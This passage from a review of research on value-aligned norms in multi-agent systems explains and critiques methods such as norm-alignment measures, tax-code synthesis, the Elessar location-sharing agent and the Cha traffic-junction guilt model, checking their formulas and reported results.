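### Measuring what a norm does to a value

All these methods rely on someone to declare in advance which norm supports which value. According to *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (2023), researchers often use such declarations but seldom give them a mathematical form. One exception is *Value alignment* (2021), in which Carles Sierra, Osman and colleagues give a definition that derives the link from what happens once the norm is in force.

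They describe the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A value is a preference over states. The number $\mathrm{Prf}^{\alpha}_{v}(s,s')$, between −1 and 1, is how much agent $\alpha$ prefers state $s'$ to state $s$ under value $v$. Someone who values gender equality, for example, prefers a state with equal pay to one without it. A norm changes which states actions lead to. With a 20% tax, for example, payday leaves a worker richer by 80% of the salary instead of all of it.

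The alignment of norm $n$ with value $v$ is the average preference over every step of every path that the world can take under the norm:

$$\mathrm{Algn}^{\alpha}_{n,v} = \frac{\sum_{p}\sum_{d=1}^{|p|} \mathrm{Prf}^{\alpha}_{v}\big(p_I[d],\,p_F[d]\big)}{\sum_{p}|p|}.$$

Here $|p|$ is the number of steps in path $p$, and $p_I[d]$ and $p_F[d]$ are the states before and after step $d$. A positive result means that the norm promotes the value from that agent's point of view, and a negative result means that the norm demotes it. Since a world may have too many paths to list, Sierra and colleagues suggest sampling paths at random and cutting them to a fixed length.

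Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, restated the definition for Markov decision processes, the standard model of the environment in reinforcement learning, and applied it to a driverless car. The car can be safe, unsafe or in an accident. The step from safe to unsafe counts as −0.2 and the step from unsafe to accident as −0.4, so a path with both steps averages −0.3. Over the four paths under a norm of driving fast when safe, they put the average at about −0.22. Under a norm of always driving slowly, the car stays safe, so the alignment is 0.

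The slow norm rightly comes out ahead. But the formula measures change rather than level, so a norm that keeps a safe car safe scores 0, as the slow norm does here. A score therefore means little unless it is compared with another norm's score in the same world. The formula also weights every path equally, so a one-in-a-million crash counts as much as an ordinary trip home. Sierra and colleagues point out that known probabilities could replace the equal weights. Barez and Torr acknowledge that their version has not yet been empirically validated.

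### Searching for a tax code

Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, turned the measurement of alignment into a method of design, which they developed further in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (2022). Their designer does not choose among finished norms but writes norms with adjustable numbers, such as a tax rate, and lets a computer search for the best settings. For each value the designer supplies a function $f_v$ that scores a state of the society between −1 and 1. The alignment of a set of norms $N$ is the score that the society can be expected to have at the end of a simulation:

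$$\mathrm{Algn}_{N,v} = \mathbb{E}\big[f_v(s_{\text{final}})\big].$$

Scoring the final state solves the problem of the safe car, because a norm that preserves a good state now gets a high score.

The example is a society of 200 agents, each starting with wealth between 0 and 100. In each round the agents pay tax into a common fund, which grows by 5% and is then returned to them. Ten agents always try to evade the tax. The agents are divided by wealth into five equal groups. Four norms set the tax rate for each group, the share of the fund each group gets back, the chance of catching an evader, which cannot exceed 50%, and the fine. The designer scores equality as $1 - 2G$, where $G$ is the Gini index of wealth. Fairness here means that evaders should suffer for evading, so its score is $2q - 1$, where $q$ is the share of evaders who end up in the poorest group.

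A genetic algorithm searched for tax codes by keeping a population of 100 candidates and repeatedly combining the better ones to produce new candidates. It scored each candidate by simulating 500 histories of ten rounds. The table gives the results, with the Gini index and the share of evaders calculated from the alignment scores.

| Norms chosen to promote | Alignment with equality | Alignment with fairness | Final Gini index | Evaders in the poorest group |
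|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no taxes) | 0.34 | −0.59 | 0.330 | 20% |
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 | 0.025 | 36% |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.200 | 97% |
| Both, by multiplying their scores | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.145 | 94% |
| Whichever of the two does worse | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.130 | 87% |

The norms for equality tax every group at between 20% and 35% and return the fund in roughly similar shares. They nearly eliminate inequality, but most of the evaders end up as the richest agents. The norms for fairness tax the two richest groups at 72% and 66%, give 42% of the fund to the middle group, and tax the poorest group at 1% while giving it 2% of the fund. Montes and Sierra explain that this takes wealth from the upper groups, where uncaught evaders end up, and leaves evaders who have already fallen to the bottom no way to recover.

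The poorest group has 40 members and there are only ten evaders, so the norms also keep at least 30 agents there who have paid their taxes. The fairness score of 0.93 does not reflect this, because the function measures only where the evaders are. Montes and Sierra note that these norms impoverish many law-abiding agents. The search would have taken this harm into account if it had included a measure of minimum experience. The search in the last row of the table resembles maximin because it raises the lower of the two alignments as far as it can, but it protects the neglected value rather than the worst-off agent.

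Montes and Sierra also measured how much each norm contributed, using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among members of a team. They added the norms one at a time in every possible order and averaged the improvement each one brought. Tax collection accounted for 0.50 of the total improvement of 0.61 in equality, and redistribution for only 0.03. They concluded that wealth becomes more equal as soon as taxes are collected, before the money is returned. That inference is doubtful. A flat tax takes the same proportion from everyone and leaves the Gini index unchanged, and the rates here are not far from flat. The researchers "removed" the redistribution norm by replacing it with equal shares for all five groups, so money was still being redistributed, and the resulting improvement was attributed to tax collection.

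Other researchers have extended the search to several values at once. *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani, 2023), for example, combines multi-objective evolutionary algorithms with decentralised reasoning, so that the method can also handle agents that differ from one another.

### Negotiating over norms

A tax authority can impose its own definition of fairness, but when a hospital, its patients and a security agency have to share one system, each may put a different value first and none can dictate the norms. In *Nova*, Aydoğan, Kafalı and colleagues (2021) therefore treat writing norms as a negotiation. Each party's requirements are expressed as values, such as patient safety, privacy or national security. A software agent offers a complete set of norms, then revises it to promote its own values. To do this, it uses a list of revision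 rules and an ontology, a formal description of the domain's concepts and how they relate.

Aydoğan and colleagues tested the framework with human participants, who negotiated against the agent and against a baseline strategy. The two sides reached better agreements, and faster, with the agent than with the baseline, and the effect was large. Participants also found negotiations with the agent more collaborative and transparent, though this effect was large only in some settings.

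This is the only study described here that tried such a method with people, and it supports the claim that an agent can bargain over norms in a way that people find workable. It did not put the agreed norms into operation, so we don't know whether they would have protected patients or privacy. Bargaining also serves those who take part in it, so if no negotiator represents undocumented patients, two parties can reach an agreement that suits them both but harms those patients.

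### Whose values, and who would comply

In the selection methods, the authority ranks the values. Serramia and colleagues suggest that the ranking could reflect preferences the society shares or an elected government's programme. When the authority ranks two values equally, their 2018 method breaks the tie with a virtual coin toss, and when it cannot compare two values, the method uses random numbers to decide which counts for more. This keeps the solver from stalling, but a society that has not decided between privacy and security may then get different norms each time the method is run.

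A society may also have no single ranking. Suppose a third of its members rank privacy first, safety second and equality third, another third rank safety, equality, privacy, and the rest rank equality, privacy, safety. Two thirds prefer privacy to safety, two thirds prefer safety to equality, and two thirds prefer equality to privacy. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle, as the Marquis de Condorcet observed in the eighteenth century. Anyone who turns these opinions into a single ranking has to favour some members over others.

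Sierra and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from each agent's own preferences and combining them, for example by taking the mean. But a mean can hide a minority's loss. If a norm brings nine agents a gain of 0.2 each and the tenth a loss of 0.9, the average is $(1.8 - 0.9)/10 = 0.09$, and the norm counts as aligned with the value. If the group's score is instead that of its worst-off member, it is −0.9. Barez and Torr accept that the choice between a utilitarian and an egalitarian method can profoundly affect the result. With simple averages, combining the agents first gives the same result as combining the values first, but Sierra and colleagues note that with other methods the order can matter.

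Personal agents such as Elessar work with the preferences of their own users, so they do not need one ranking for everybody. Other researchers try to learn value systems from behaviour. Any ranking will go out of date because, as Ajmeri and colleagues point out, members come and go and their values change.

Even a perfect ranking of norms would not make agents obey them. In the tax example, 190 agents pay whatever the norms demand and never consider evasion. Montes and Sierra made this simplification deliberately and expect the best norms to depend on how agents decide. Under the norms for fairness, an agent in the second-richest group with a wealth of 100 hands over 72 if it pays. If it evades, the authority catches it 45% of the time and can take at most all 100, so evasion costs it at most 45 on average. The norms for both values together are even easier to exploit, since they tax four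 of the five groups at between 56% and 79%, and the authority catches only 31% of evaders. Self-interested agents would stop paying, and the society would have more than ten evaders.

In *Off-line Synthesis of Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (2018), Javier Morales, Michael Wooldridge and colleagues judged norms by whether agents would comply with them. Their method simulates a society, identifies the situations in which agents come into conflict, and gives different agents different norms for handling those situations. Norms whose followers do well spread through the population, and the others die out. A set of norms is evolutionarily stable if, once the population has adopted it, an agent gains nothing by switching to another. In simulated traffic, the method produced norms that coordinated the cars and that each car had reason to follow.

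Stability does not guarantee fairness. A norm that makes east-west traffic always yield can be stable, because a driver who breaks it risks a crash, however long that driver has been waiting. A designer who cares about both could search only the stable norms for the best-aligned ones. In the tax example, this would rule out three of the four tax codes that the searches found. The authority can catch at most half of the evaders and take at most all their wealth, so a tax above 50% gives a self-interested agent a reason to evade. Only the tax code for equality stays below that rate, and it is also the one that lets the evaders grow rich.

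## Personal agents that weigh users' values against norms, 2017 to 2020

A public authority that chooses norms by the values they support decides in advance which value should prevail, but it cannot foresee every case. A program that acts for one person will still meet situations in which two norms conflict or a norm requires something its user does not want. Between 2017 and 2020, several researchers designed agents that settle such conflicts as they arise by calculating how well each available action would serve the values of the people it affects.

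### A meal robot with one user

*No Pizza for You* (Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that chooses and serves meals for an elderly person. The robot compares plans by their effects on four values: the user's desire for particular food, health, wealth and sustainability. Programmers usually fix the order in which such an agent tries its plans. The same values can guide quite different decisions. For example, someone trying to lose weight may still have cake on a birthday, but concern for health is then a reason to walk to the shop instead of driving.

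Each value $v$ has a target $T(v)$ and a level $L(v)$. The level falls over time if nothing promotes the value, so a neglected value becomes more urgent. The robot picks the plan that minimises

$$\sum_{v} \mathrm{sal}(v)\,\big(\max\{T(v)-L(v),\,0\}\big)^2,$$

where $L(v)$ is the level after the plan and $\mathrm{sal}(v)$ is the weight of the value in that situation. Because of the square, one large shortfall counts for more than several small ones with the same total. A value that is already above its target adds nothing.

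In the main example, all four weights are equal, all targets are 100, and the levels of desire, health, wealth and sustainability are 110, 50, 80 and 20. A frozen meal would change these levels by +10, +10, −7 and +15, and a pizza from a local shop by +20, −3, −20 and +8.5. Cranefield and colleagues report that the pizza is the best choice, but under their formula, where lower scores are better, the pizza scores $53^2 + 40^2 + 71.5^2 \approx 9{,}521$ and the frozen meal $40^2 + 27^2 + 65^2 = 6{,}554$. Desire adds nothing to either score because it is already above its target, and the frozen meal does better on each of the other three values. Either the printed numbers or the printed result must be wrong.

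The robot considers only one person's values. Cranefield and colleagues left decisions that involve several agents to future work.

### Sharing a location when a companion objects

Elessar, the framework that Ajmeri and colleagues published in 2020, is meant for decisions that affect several people. Each agent has one primary user and may have other stakeholders, who are people its actions affect. The running example is a phone app that can share its user's location with everyone, common friends, the people present or specific people.

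Frank, a high-school student, enjoys using the app and likes social recognition. He has committed to sharing his location with his mother, Grace, when he is away from home. At a mathematics contest at Yale, the app can post his location publicly. This keeps the commitment and promotes his pleasure and recognition, but somewhat reduces his privacy and security. Later he meets his uncle Harold in Times Square. Harold values privacy and prohibits Frank from revealing Harold's location publicly. Posting that they are both there would keep the commitment to Grace but break Harold's prohibition.

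Elessar does not force its agents to comply with norms. An agent estimates numerically how far each action would promote each value, taking into account whether the action complies with the norms and which sanctions might follow. It can therefore break a norm if the values favoring the violation are strong enough. This allows it to act when two norms conflict, but it also means that a prohibition protects Harold only as far as the estimates reflect it.

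### How Elessar ranks the options

Ajmeri and colleagues adapted VIKOR, an existing method for choosing among options that several criteria rank differently. Each criterion here is one value of one person, such as Harold's privacy. Suppose action $a$ gives criterion $v$ the utility $f_v(a)$. Let $f_v^*$ and $f_v^-$ be the highest and lowest utilities that any available action gives it, and let $w_v$ be its weight. The weighted shortfall of the action on that criterion is

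$$d_v(a) = w_v\,\frac{f_v^* - f_v(a)}{f_v^* - f_v^-},$$

or 0 if every action gives the same utility. The shortfall is 0 for the action that serves the criterion best and equals the full weight for the one that serves it worst. The agent then calculates two scores for each action, the total shortfall $S$ and the largest single shortfall $R$:

$$S_a = \sum_v d_v(a), \qquad R_a = \max_v d_v(a).$$

Finally it rescales both scores so that the best action gets 0 and the worst gets 1, and blends them:

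$$Q_a = k\,\frac{S_a - S^*}{S^- - S^*} + (1-k)\,\frac{R_a - R^*}{R^- - R^*}.$$

The asterisk marks the lowest score among the actions and the minus sign the highest. The number $k$, which is 0.5 in the example, sets how much the total counts relative to the largest shortfall. The agent prefers the action with the lowest $Q$.

In Times Square, Harold's privacy has a weight of 4, Frank's pleasure and recognition have 2 each, and everything else has 1. Four of the eight criteria have the same utility under every option, so only the other four affect the choice.

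| Weighted shortfall | Share with everyone | Share with common friends | Share only with Grace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank's pleasure | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Frank's recognition | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Frank's security | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Harold's privacy | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total, $S$ | 4.5 | 6 | 5 |
| Largest, $R$ | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Blend, $Q$ | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

Sharing with everyone has the lowest total shortfall but leaves Harold's privacy with a shortfall of 4. Sharing only with Grace has a slightly higher total and a much lower maximum. Its first term of $Q$ is $0.5 \times (5-4.5)/(6-4.5)$, or 0.17, and its second is 0, so it ranks first.

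If two options have nearly equal scores, the agent may pick either. Ajmeri and colleagues use a threshold $h$, which reflects the user's attitude to risk, to set how large the higher-scoring option's lead has to be. Here the lead is 0.33.

The result is sensitive to the inputs. If $k$ were above 0.75, sharing with everyone would win. If Harold's privacy had a weight of 3 instead of 4, sharing with everyone and sharing only with Grace would tie at 0.50. They would also tie if the app had no option to share with common friends. That option ranks last, but including it raises the highest total from 5 to 6, so the total of 5 for sharing only with Grace is no longer the worst. A designer could therefore change the app's decision by adding an option that ranks last.

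### Whether the ranking follows Rawls

Ajmeri and colleagues say that blending $S$ and $R$ conforms to Rawls's maximin principle. According to them, minimising $S$ maximises society's total utility, and minimising $R$ ensures fairness. Both claims can be checked against the Times Square example. Ajmeri and colleagues define a person's experience as the weighted sum of that person's utilities, which gives the following totals.

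| Weighted utility | Share with everyone | Share with common friends | Share only with Grace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 5.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Harold | 1.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Both together | 6.5 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Worse-off person | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The winning option leaves Frank with 0.5, the lowest utility either person gets under any option, so maximin would rule it out. It has the highest total utility, but sharing with everyone has the lowest $S$, so a low $S$ does not guarantee a high total. The discrepancy arises because $S$ divides each shortfall by the range of utilities for that criterion. Harold's privacy ranges from 0 to 1.5 and the other criteria that matter range from 0 to 1, so the division reduces the influence of Harold's privacy by a third.

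$R$ does not protect Frank because it measures only the largest shortfall on a single value of a single person. Frank loses 2 on pleasure, 2 on recognition and 1 on security, a total of 5, more than Harold's 4 under the other options, but $R$ counts only a loss of 2. If the agent added up each person's shortfalls before taking the maximum, the three options would score 4, 4 and 5. Sharing with everyone would then have the lowest total and tie for the lowest maximum, so the app would post Harold's whereabouts publicly. Under Elessar's method, a person who loses a little on several values gets less protection than one who loses the same total on a single value.

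The app's choice can still be defended. Before the division by ranges, Harold would lose 6 compared with his best outcome if Frank shared with everyone, while Frank loses 4.5 if the app tells only Grace. Keeping the larger loss small is a reasonable aim, and most people would probably agree that Frank should respect his uncle's request. But that means minimising the greatest regret, which is a different principle from maximin. Regret measures how far people fall below their best possible outcome, so minimising it can favour somebody who is already well off and stands to lose a lot. Rawls also intended his principle for the basic institutions of a society, and it is not obvious that it should govern a single decision about a phone.

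### The simulated test

To obtain realistic preferences, Ajmeri and colleagues surveyed 58 university students, 81% of them men. They answered questions about their attitudes to privacy and then chose sharing policies for eight situations. The situations included a graduation ceremony, a night hike, a hurricane, a bar visited with a fake ID and a drug rehabilitation centre, and the companions varied. In a second round, the survey also listed which values sharing or not sharing would promote or demote, out of pleasure, privacy, recognition and security.

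The researchers then simulated a society of 580 agents, ten for each respondent. Each agent had about ten links to others as co-workers, friends or family. At every step it moved to one of the eight places at random and chose whether to share its user's location with everyone, with friends, with companions or with no one. They ran each setting three times for 2,000 steps and compared Elessar with three simpler strategies:

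- The primary-user strategy considers only the preferences of the agent's own user, which is how location sharing works on most social networks.
- The conservative strategy adopts the most restrictive policy that anyone present prefers.
- The majority strategy adopts the most common preference.

In the society that mirrored the survey, the results were as follows.

| Strategy | Mean experience | Best in an interaction | Worst in an interaction | Fairness |
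|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elessar | 1.305 | 3.071 | −0.568 | 0.279 |
| Primary user | 1.226 | 3.013 | −1.138 | 0.247 |
| Conservative | 1.065 | 3.069 | −1.554 | 0.218 |
| Majority | 1.276 | 3.075 | −1.154 | 0.241 |

Fairness here is 1 divided by the gap between the best-off and the worst-off user over 100 steps. Elessar scored 0.279, a gap of about 3.6, and the majority strategy scored 0.241, a gap of about 4.1.

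Elessar's advantage is much greater for the worst-off users than on average. Compared with the majority strategy, its mean experience is only 2% higher, while its worst experience, though still negative, is about half as bad. The conservative strategy does worst on every measure except the best experience. Maximum secrecy doesn't protect people in this simulation, because many users want to share their location in some situations.

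Of three further societies, one consisted mostly of people who were cautious about privacy, one of people who decided case by case, and one of people who were casual about privacy. Elessar had the best worst-case experience and the highest fairness in all three. In the casual society, however, the majority strategy had a slightly higher mean, 1.387 against Elessar's 1.383.

An earlier version of the study, in Ajmeri's 2019 dissertation *Engineering Multiagent Systems for Ethics Aware and Privacy Respecting Social Computing*, used the same method under the name Yumbo but with different utilities. The majority strategy had the higher mean in the cautious society, 1.551 against 1.535, and the VIKOR agents were ahead in the casual one. The worst experience was again least bad under VIKOR in every society. The advantage for the worst-off therefore held up when the utilities changed, but the small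 differences in the mean did not.

Ajmeri and colleagues report that Elessar's advantages in the mixed society were statistically significant and that the effects were large, meaning that each difference exceeded 0.8 standard deviations of the comparison strategy's results. Elessar's mean is only 0.029 higher than the majority strategy's, so the standard deviation in that comparison must be below about 0.04. A standard deviation that small can only describe how the society's average fluctuated over time, because individual experiences ranged from below −1 to above 3. The difference of 0.029 is tiny compared with that range.

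A more serious limitation is that Elessar's agents choose actions using much the same utilities that are later used to score them. The researchers set these utilities in advance from the survey answers. For example, if a user at a conference wants to share with no one, that policy gives a privacy utility of 1, and sharing with companions gives 0.5. An agent that knows these numbers for everyone present and tries to avoid large shortfalls should do better for the worst-off person than one that only counts votes. The simulation confirms this across many combinations of people, though the Times Square example shows that it need not hold in each case. The simulation does not establish that real users would be more satisfied.

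The comparison also omits the two most informative alternatives, a strategy that picks the action with the highest total utility and one that directly maximises the utility of the worst-off person present. Ajmeri and colleagues describe the majority strategy as corresponding to utility maximisation, but it came second on the mean, which could hardly have happened if it really maximised total utility. Without the two missing strategies, we cannot tell how much total utility Elessar gives up for fairness, or how close it comes to maximin.

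### Whether people's stated values can guide an agent

The method needs numbers for what people value, and surveys may not be a reliable source. In the same year as Elessar, three of its four authors and Catholijn Jonker argued that asking people directly which values they prefer is likely to be futile. They cited an experiment by Dries Bostyn and others in which people's answers to hypothetical moral dilemmas did not predict what they did in a real one. Murukannaiah and colleagues wanted agents to learn value preferences by observing what their users do, whether the users approve of the agents' actions, and how other people sanction them.

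An earlier pilot also suggests that stated preferences depend on how the question is asked. In *Designing Ethical Personal Agents* (2018), Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues asked 33 computer science students to choose sharing policies for the same eight places, first without and then with information about the values at stake. The information significantly changed their choices for the night hike and the hurricane, where sharing promotes safety but reduces privacy, and participants generally chose safety. The researchers called their sample small and biased. Elessar's survey gave its respondents the same kind of information, which may have shaped some of the preferences it collected, though those preferences may also be better considered.

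In a larger study, *Automatic Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Supportive Technology Based on User Values*, Kayal, Brinkman and colleagues (2018) tested whether values help to predict how people want an agent to resolve a conflict of norms. They recruited 396 participants online to play a parent or an eight-year-old child in stories about sharing locations within a family. Participants wrote commitments for a location-sharing app to follow, some of which conflicted. For instance, one commitment might require a daughter's phone to share her location whenever she is at the park, while another forbids sharing between three and five o'clock. Participants then chose which of the conflicting commitments they would rather keep.

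Participants also divided a pie chart among five values (friendship, privacy, safety, independence and responsibility), once for their values in general and once for each commitment. Kayal and colleagues predicted that people would prefer the commitment whose chart was closer to their general one. They compared this prediction with predictions based on simpler information about the 1,067 conflicts that arose.

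| Information used, besides which commitment came later | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 68.4% |
| Values | 72.3% to 75.1% |
| Whether each commitment requires or forbids sharing | 77.6% |
| Values and type of commitment | up to 77.9% |

Values carry information about what people want, but here they added almost nothing once the model included which commitment required sharing and which forbade it. Participants tended to favour the commitment that required sharing. This is a weaker case for reasoning about values than Elessar's design assumes, although Kayal and colleagues' participants were choosing between their own commitments, while Elessar has to reconcile several people. Charts averaged over all participants predicted choices at least as well as each person's own chart for a commitment, so an agent might not have to ask every user what every norm is good for.

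### Ethics at the level of the whole system

Elessar handles one decision at a time and keeps no record of whose wishes it put second before. If Frank spends every weekend with relatives like Harold, the app may put his wishes second each time without compensating him. The meal robot's falling value levels are one way to keep such a record, but that robot has only one user. Elessar can also leave out people with a stake in the decision. The Times Square calculation has no criteria for Grace's values, even though the commitment is to her.

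Murukannaiah and colleagues proposed treating ethics as a property of the whole system of people, organisations and agents. They distinguish two "ethical postures". An individual posture is how an agent responds to the preferences of others whom its actions affect. A systemic posture is the principle, such as an egalitarian or utilitarian criterion, by which the designers specify the system in light of everyone's preferences. The two can diverge because the people who use a system may not share the values of those who specified it. Some of the people affected may not take part at all, as when a nurse and a physician make the decisions about a patient's hospital transfer, generally without the patient.

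On this view, designers would check a system's norms before putting it into use. Formal verification might reveal, for example, that a phone app always puts safety before privacy and so rings loudly whenever a family member calls. A simulation could then show a user who travels constantly for meetings how often such an app would break the norms around it and draw sanctions. The proposal is a research agenda and includes no working system or test. It also conflicts with Elessar on one point. Murukannaiah and colleagues hold that value preferences cannot in general be interpreted as expected utilities, but Elessar must turn them into numbers before it can rank anything.

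In a companion article, *From Machine Ethics to Internet Ethics*, Murukannaiah and Singh (2020) connect a system's fairness with its members' ability to avoid both exploiting others and being exploited. They give the example of neighbours who agree to run their washing machines at different times to reduce peak electricity demand. The arrangement depends on residents reporting their preferences truthfully, and those willing to be flexible should not bear an unfair share of the burden.

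Elessar is open to this kind of exploitation. Suppose Frank claims that his pleasure has a weight of 4 instead of 2. The largest shortfall is then 4 under every option, so only the total matters, and sharing with everyone wins. Limiting each person to a fixed sum of weights would not prevent this, because Frank could take the two extra points from his own privacy and security. Harold, who reported his preferences honestly, would lose his privacy because Frank exaggerated. The simulations do not test for such behaviour, since their agents treat the surveyed preferences as accurate.

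Ajmeri and colleagues acknowledge exploitation by unethical agents as an obvious challenge, and regard it as partly an unavoidable consequence of acting ethically. They suggest that sanctions and guilt might limit it. They also ask how norms would emerge in a society of such agents. Elessar cannot be used to answer this question because its agents take the norms as given and do not learn.

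## Guilt and concern for others as sources of fair norms, 2020 to 2022

Cha and Fleur, two frameworks that share some researchers with Elessar, have agents learn norms from one another. Both try to make those norms fairer by having each agent take into account how others fare. Cha, the source of the junction example, models an agent's guilt about being much better off than another. In Fleur, which was tested on mask-wearing, each agent puts a fixed weight on its partner's rewards.

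### Inequity aversion

Cha's version of guilt comes from economics. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, wanted to explain why people in experiments often share money or pay to punish free-riders, yet behave selfishly in competitive markets. They proposed that some people dislike unequal outcomes enough to give up money to reduce the inequality. In a group of $n$ people with payoffs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the utility of person $i$ is

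$$U_i = x_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(x_j - x_i, 0) - \frac{\beta_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(x_i - x_j, 0).$$

The first sum covers everyone who has more than person $i$, and $\alpha_i$ measures how much $i$ minds being behind. The second covers everyone who has less, and $\beta_i$ measures how much $i$ minds being ahead, an aversion later authors often call guilt. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. They also keep $\beta_i$ between 0 and 1. At 0.5, a person who is ahead of one other player is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to that player, since the gift costs one dollar and narrows the gap by two. At 1, the person would throw a dollar away to reduce the lead, which Fehr and Schmidt consider very implausible.

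The formula accounts for why people often reject low offers in ultimatum game experiments. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. A selfish responder would accept any positive share $s$. A responder who minds being behind values a share below one half at $s - \alpha(1-2s)$, and so refuses anything under $\alpha/(1+2\alpha)$, which is a third of the money when $\alpha = 1$. In experiments, most offers are between 40% and 50%, and hardly any are below 20%.

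Two features of the theory matter for artificial agents. First, the aversion is self-centred, so people compare themselves with each of the others but do not care about inequality among those others. Second, fair-minded people do not always produce fair results, because under some conditions a single selfish player can lead all the others to contribute nothing to a shared project, even if they care a great deal about equity.

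### How a norm forms in Cha

Mashayekhi and colleagues borrowed the guilt term but not the other one. Their cars have to learn a norm before guilt plays any part. The cars move across a grid at one cell per tick, the simulation's unit of time. A car about to enter the junction sees the cells to its left, in front and to its right. If it is about to collide with another car and has no norm for what it sees, it creates a precursor to one, with the view as the antecedent and "may go" as the consequent, which leaves the car free to go or not.

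Each of the two cars then goes or stops. A car that goes while the other stops gets 5. If both go, they crash and get −6 each. A car that stops gets $-d^{1.1}$, where $d$ is the number of ticks it has waited, but never less than −6. Each car therefore does best to go if the other stops and to stop if the other goes.

A car keeps one estimate for following the norm and one for violating it, which here means one for going and one for stopping. After each encounter it updates the estimate for what it did:

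$$U_t = (1-\alpha)\,U_{t-1} + \alpha\, r_t.$$

Here $r_t$ is the payoff and $\alpha$ is a learning rate of 0.2, unrelated to the $\alpha$ in Fehr and Schmidt's formula. Suppose a car's estimates for going and stopping both start at 0. The car goes, gets through and raises its estimate for going to 1. The next time it goes, it crashes, and the estimate falls to $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-6) = -0.4$. If the car has also stopped once, for a single tick, its estimate for stopping is −0.2, which is now the higher of the two. With more encounters like these, "may go" becomes a prohibition on going, or an obligation to go if the payoffs favour going. The chance that a car tries an action at random is $e^{-0.05m}$ after $m$ encounters of the same kind, which is about 50% after 14 encounters and 5% after 60.

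A car crosses the junction only once, so it would normally leave before it had learned much. In Cha, cars therefore pass their estimates on to newcomers travelling in the same direction, so a norm persists after the cars that created it have left. This sharing also helps to explain why the norms discriminate by direction, since all eastbound cars draw on the same shared estimates.

With equal traffic on both roads, north-south cars got the right of way in 508 of 1,000 runs and east-west cars in the other 492. With 30% more traffic on the north-south road, east-west cars learned to stop. Collisions fell sharply after about 20,000 ticks, and the norms settled by about 25,000. At tick 44,000, Mashayekhi and colleagues reversed the traffic, and the norm reversed within about 6,000 ticks.

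This supports their claim that norms can adapt without a central authority. The norm is also efficient, because average delay is lower when the quieter road yields. But a process that favours the busier road will always make the smaller group wait. The process also relies on thousands of ticks of collisions, so real cars would have to learn in a simulator.

### How guilt changes the norm

Suppose the norm gives car $i$ the right of way over car $j$. If $i$ goes, it incurs the guilt

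$$\delta_{i,j} = -\beta_i \max(f_j - f_i - c,\, 0),$$

where $f_i$ and $f_j$ are the costs that the two cars have borne so far and $c$ is the difference that $i$ tolerates. The costs have to enter as positive amounts, although Mashayekhi and colleagues define them elsewhere as negative payoffs. In the experiment, $c$ was 4 and $\beta_i$ was 0.5 for every car. If $j$ has a cost of 6 and $i$ has a cost of 0, then

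$$\delta_{i,j} = -0.5 \times \max(6 - 0 - 4,\, 0) = -1.$$

Guilt cannot get any stronger with these settings, because costs stop rising at 6. A car that has waited three ticks has a cost of about 3.3 and causes no guilt, while one that has waited four has a cost of about 4.6 and causes guilt of 0.3. At a busier junction, a car that had waited 50 ticks would cause no more guilt than one that had waited six.

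Guilt accumulates because each time $i$ goes ahead regardless, it subtracts the penalty from its running utility for going. If going is worth 5 and stopping is worth −1, six penalties of 1 make the two equal, and a seventh makes stopping better. From then on, $i$ yields whenever the other car's cost exceeds its own by more than 4, and otherwise uses its right of way.

In Fehr and Schmidt's theory, the guilt weight determines how much a person would sacrifice. In Cha, any positive weight eventually leads to the same behaviour, and a larger one only leads to it sooner. The cars in effect learn an exception to the norm: north-south traffic goes first unless the other driver has waited about four ticks longer. A programmer could have written that rule directly, but learning it lets the cars attach the exception to whichever norm emerges.

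Mashayekhi and colleagues switch guilt on only after the norms have converged, because otherwise the system might never stabilise. Guilt therefore has no influence on which norm emerges. In the fairness experiment, they switched it on at tick 40,000, and the cars had learned to yield by about tick 51,000. Once guilt is on, the published algorithm also stops the cars from trying random actions, which might prevent them from relearning the norm if traffic reversed. The experiments did not test this, because they studied changing traffic and guilt separately.

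### Who gained from guilt

The benefit went to cars with the longest delays.

| Delay | Cars without guilt | Cars with guilt |
|---|---|---|
| 4 ticks | 1,917 | 2,117 |
| 5 ticks | 948 | 973 |
| 6 ticks | 650 | 425 |
| All three | 3,515 | 3,515 |

With guilt, the number of cars delayed by six ticks fell by 225, or 35%. The number delayed by four ticks or more did not change, so guilt turned some very long waits into slightly shorter ones. Without guilt, 99.5% of cars were delayed by four ticks or less. Mashayekhi and colleagues' percentiles imply a total of around half a million cars, so the 225 were fewer than one in 2,000.

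They conclude that Cha promotes Rawls's maximin doctrine. Under strict maximin, the outcomes with and without guilt are equally good, because the longest delay is six ticks in both. Guilt would be better under a refinement of the principle that compares the next-worst-off when the worst-off are equally badly off, because fewer cars then have the longest delay.

They also report that guilt lowers the average delay, citing a 2.6% reduction in the total wait for the cars in the table, or 425 ticks. This calculation leaves out all the cars with shorter delays, which make up about 99% of the traffic and probably include any car that stopped briefly to let another through. The figures therefore don't show whether yielding caused more delay than it prevented.

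When guilt was added, the Gini index for the slowest 1% or so of cars fell slightly, from 0.19 to 0.17 at the 99th percentile. At the 99.9th percentile it rose from 0 to 0.11. Mashayekhi and colleagues explain that all the cars in this last group waited six ticks before guilt was added and some waited only five afterwards, so the index rose although none of them was worse off. But 0.11 is hard to reconcile with this explanation, because the index cannot exceed 0.05 if every delay is five or six ticks.

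### Comparison with central control

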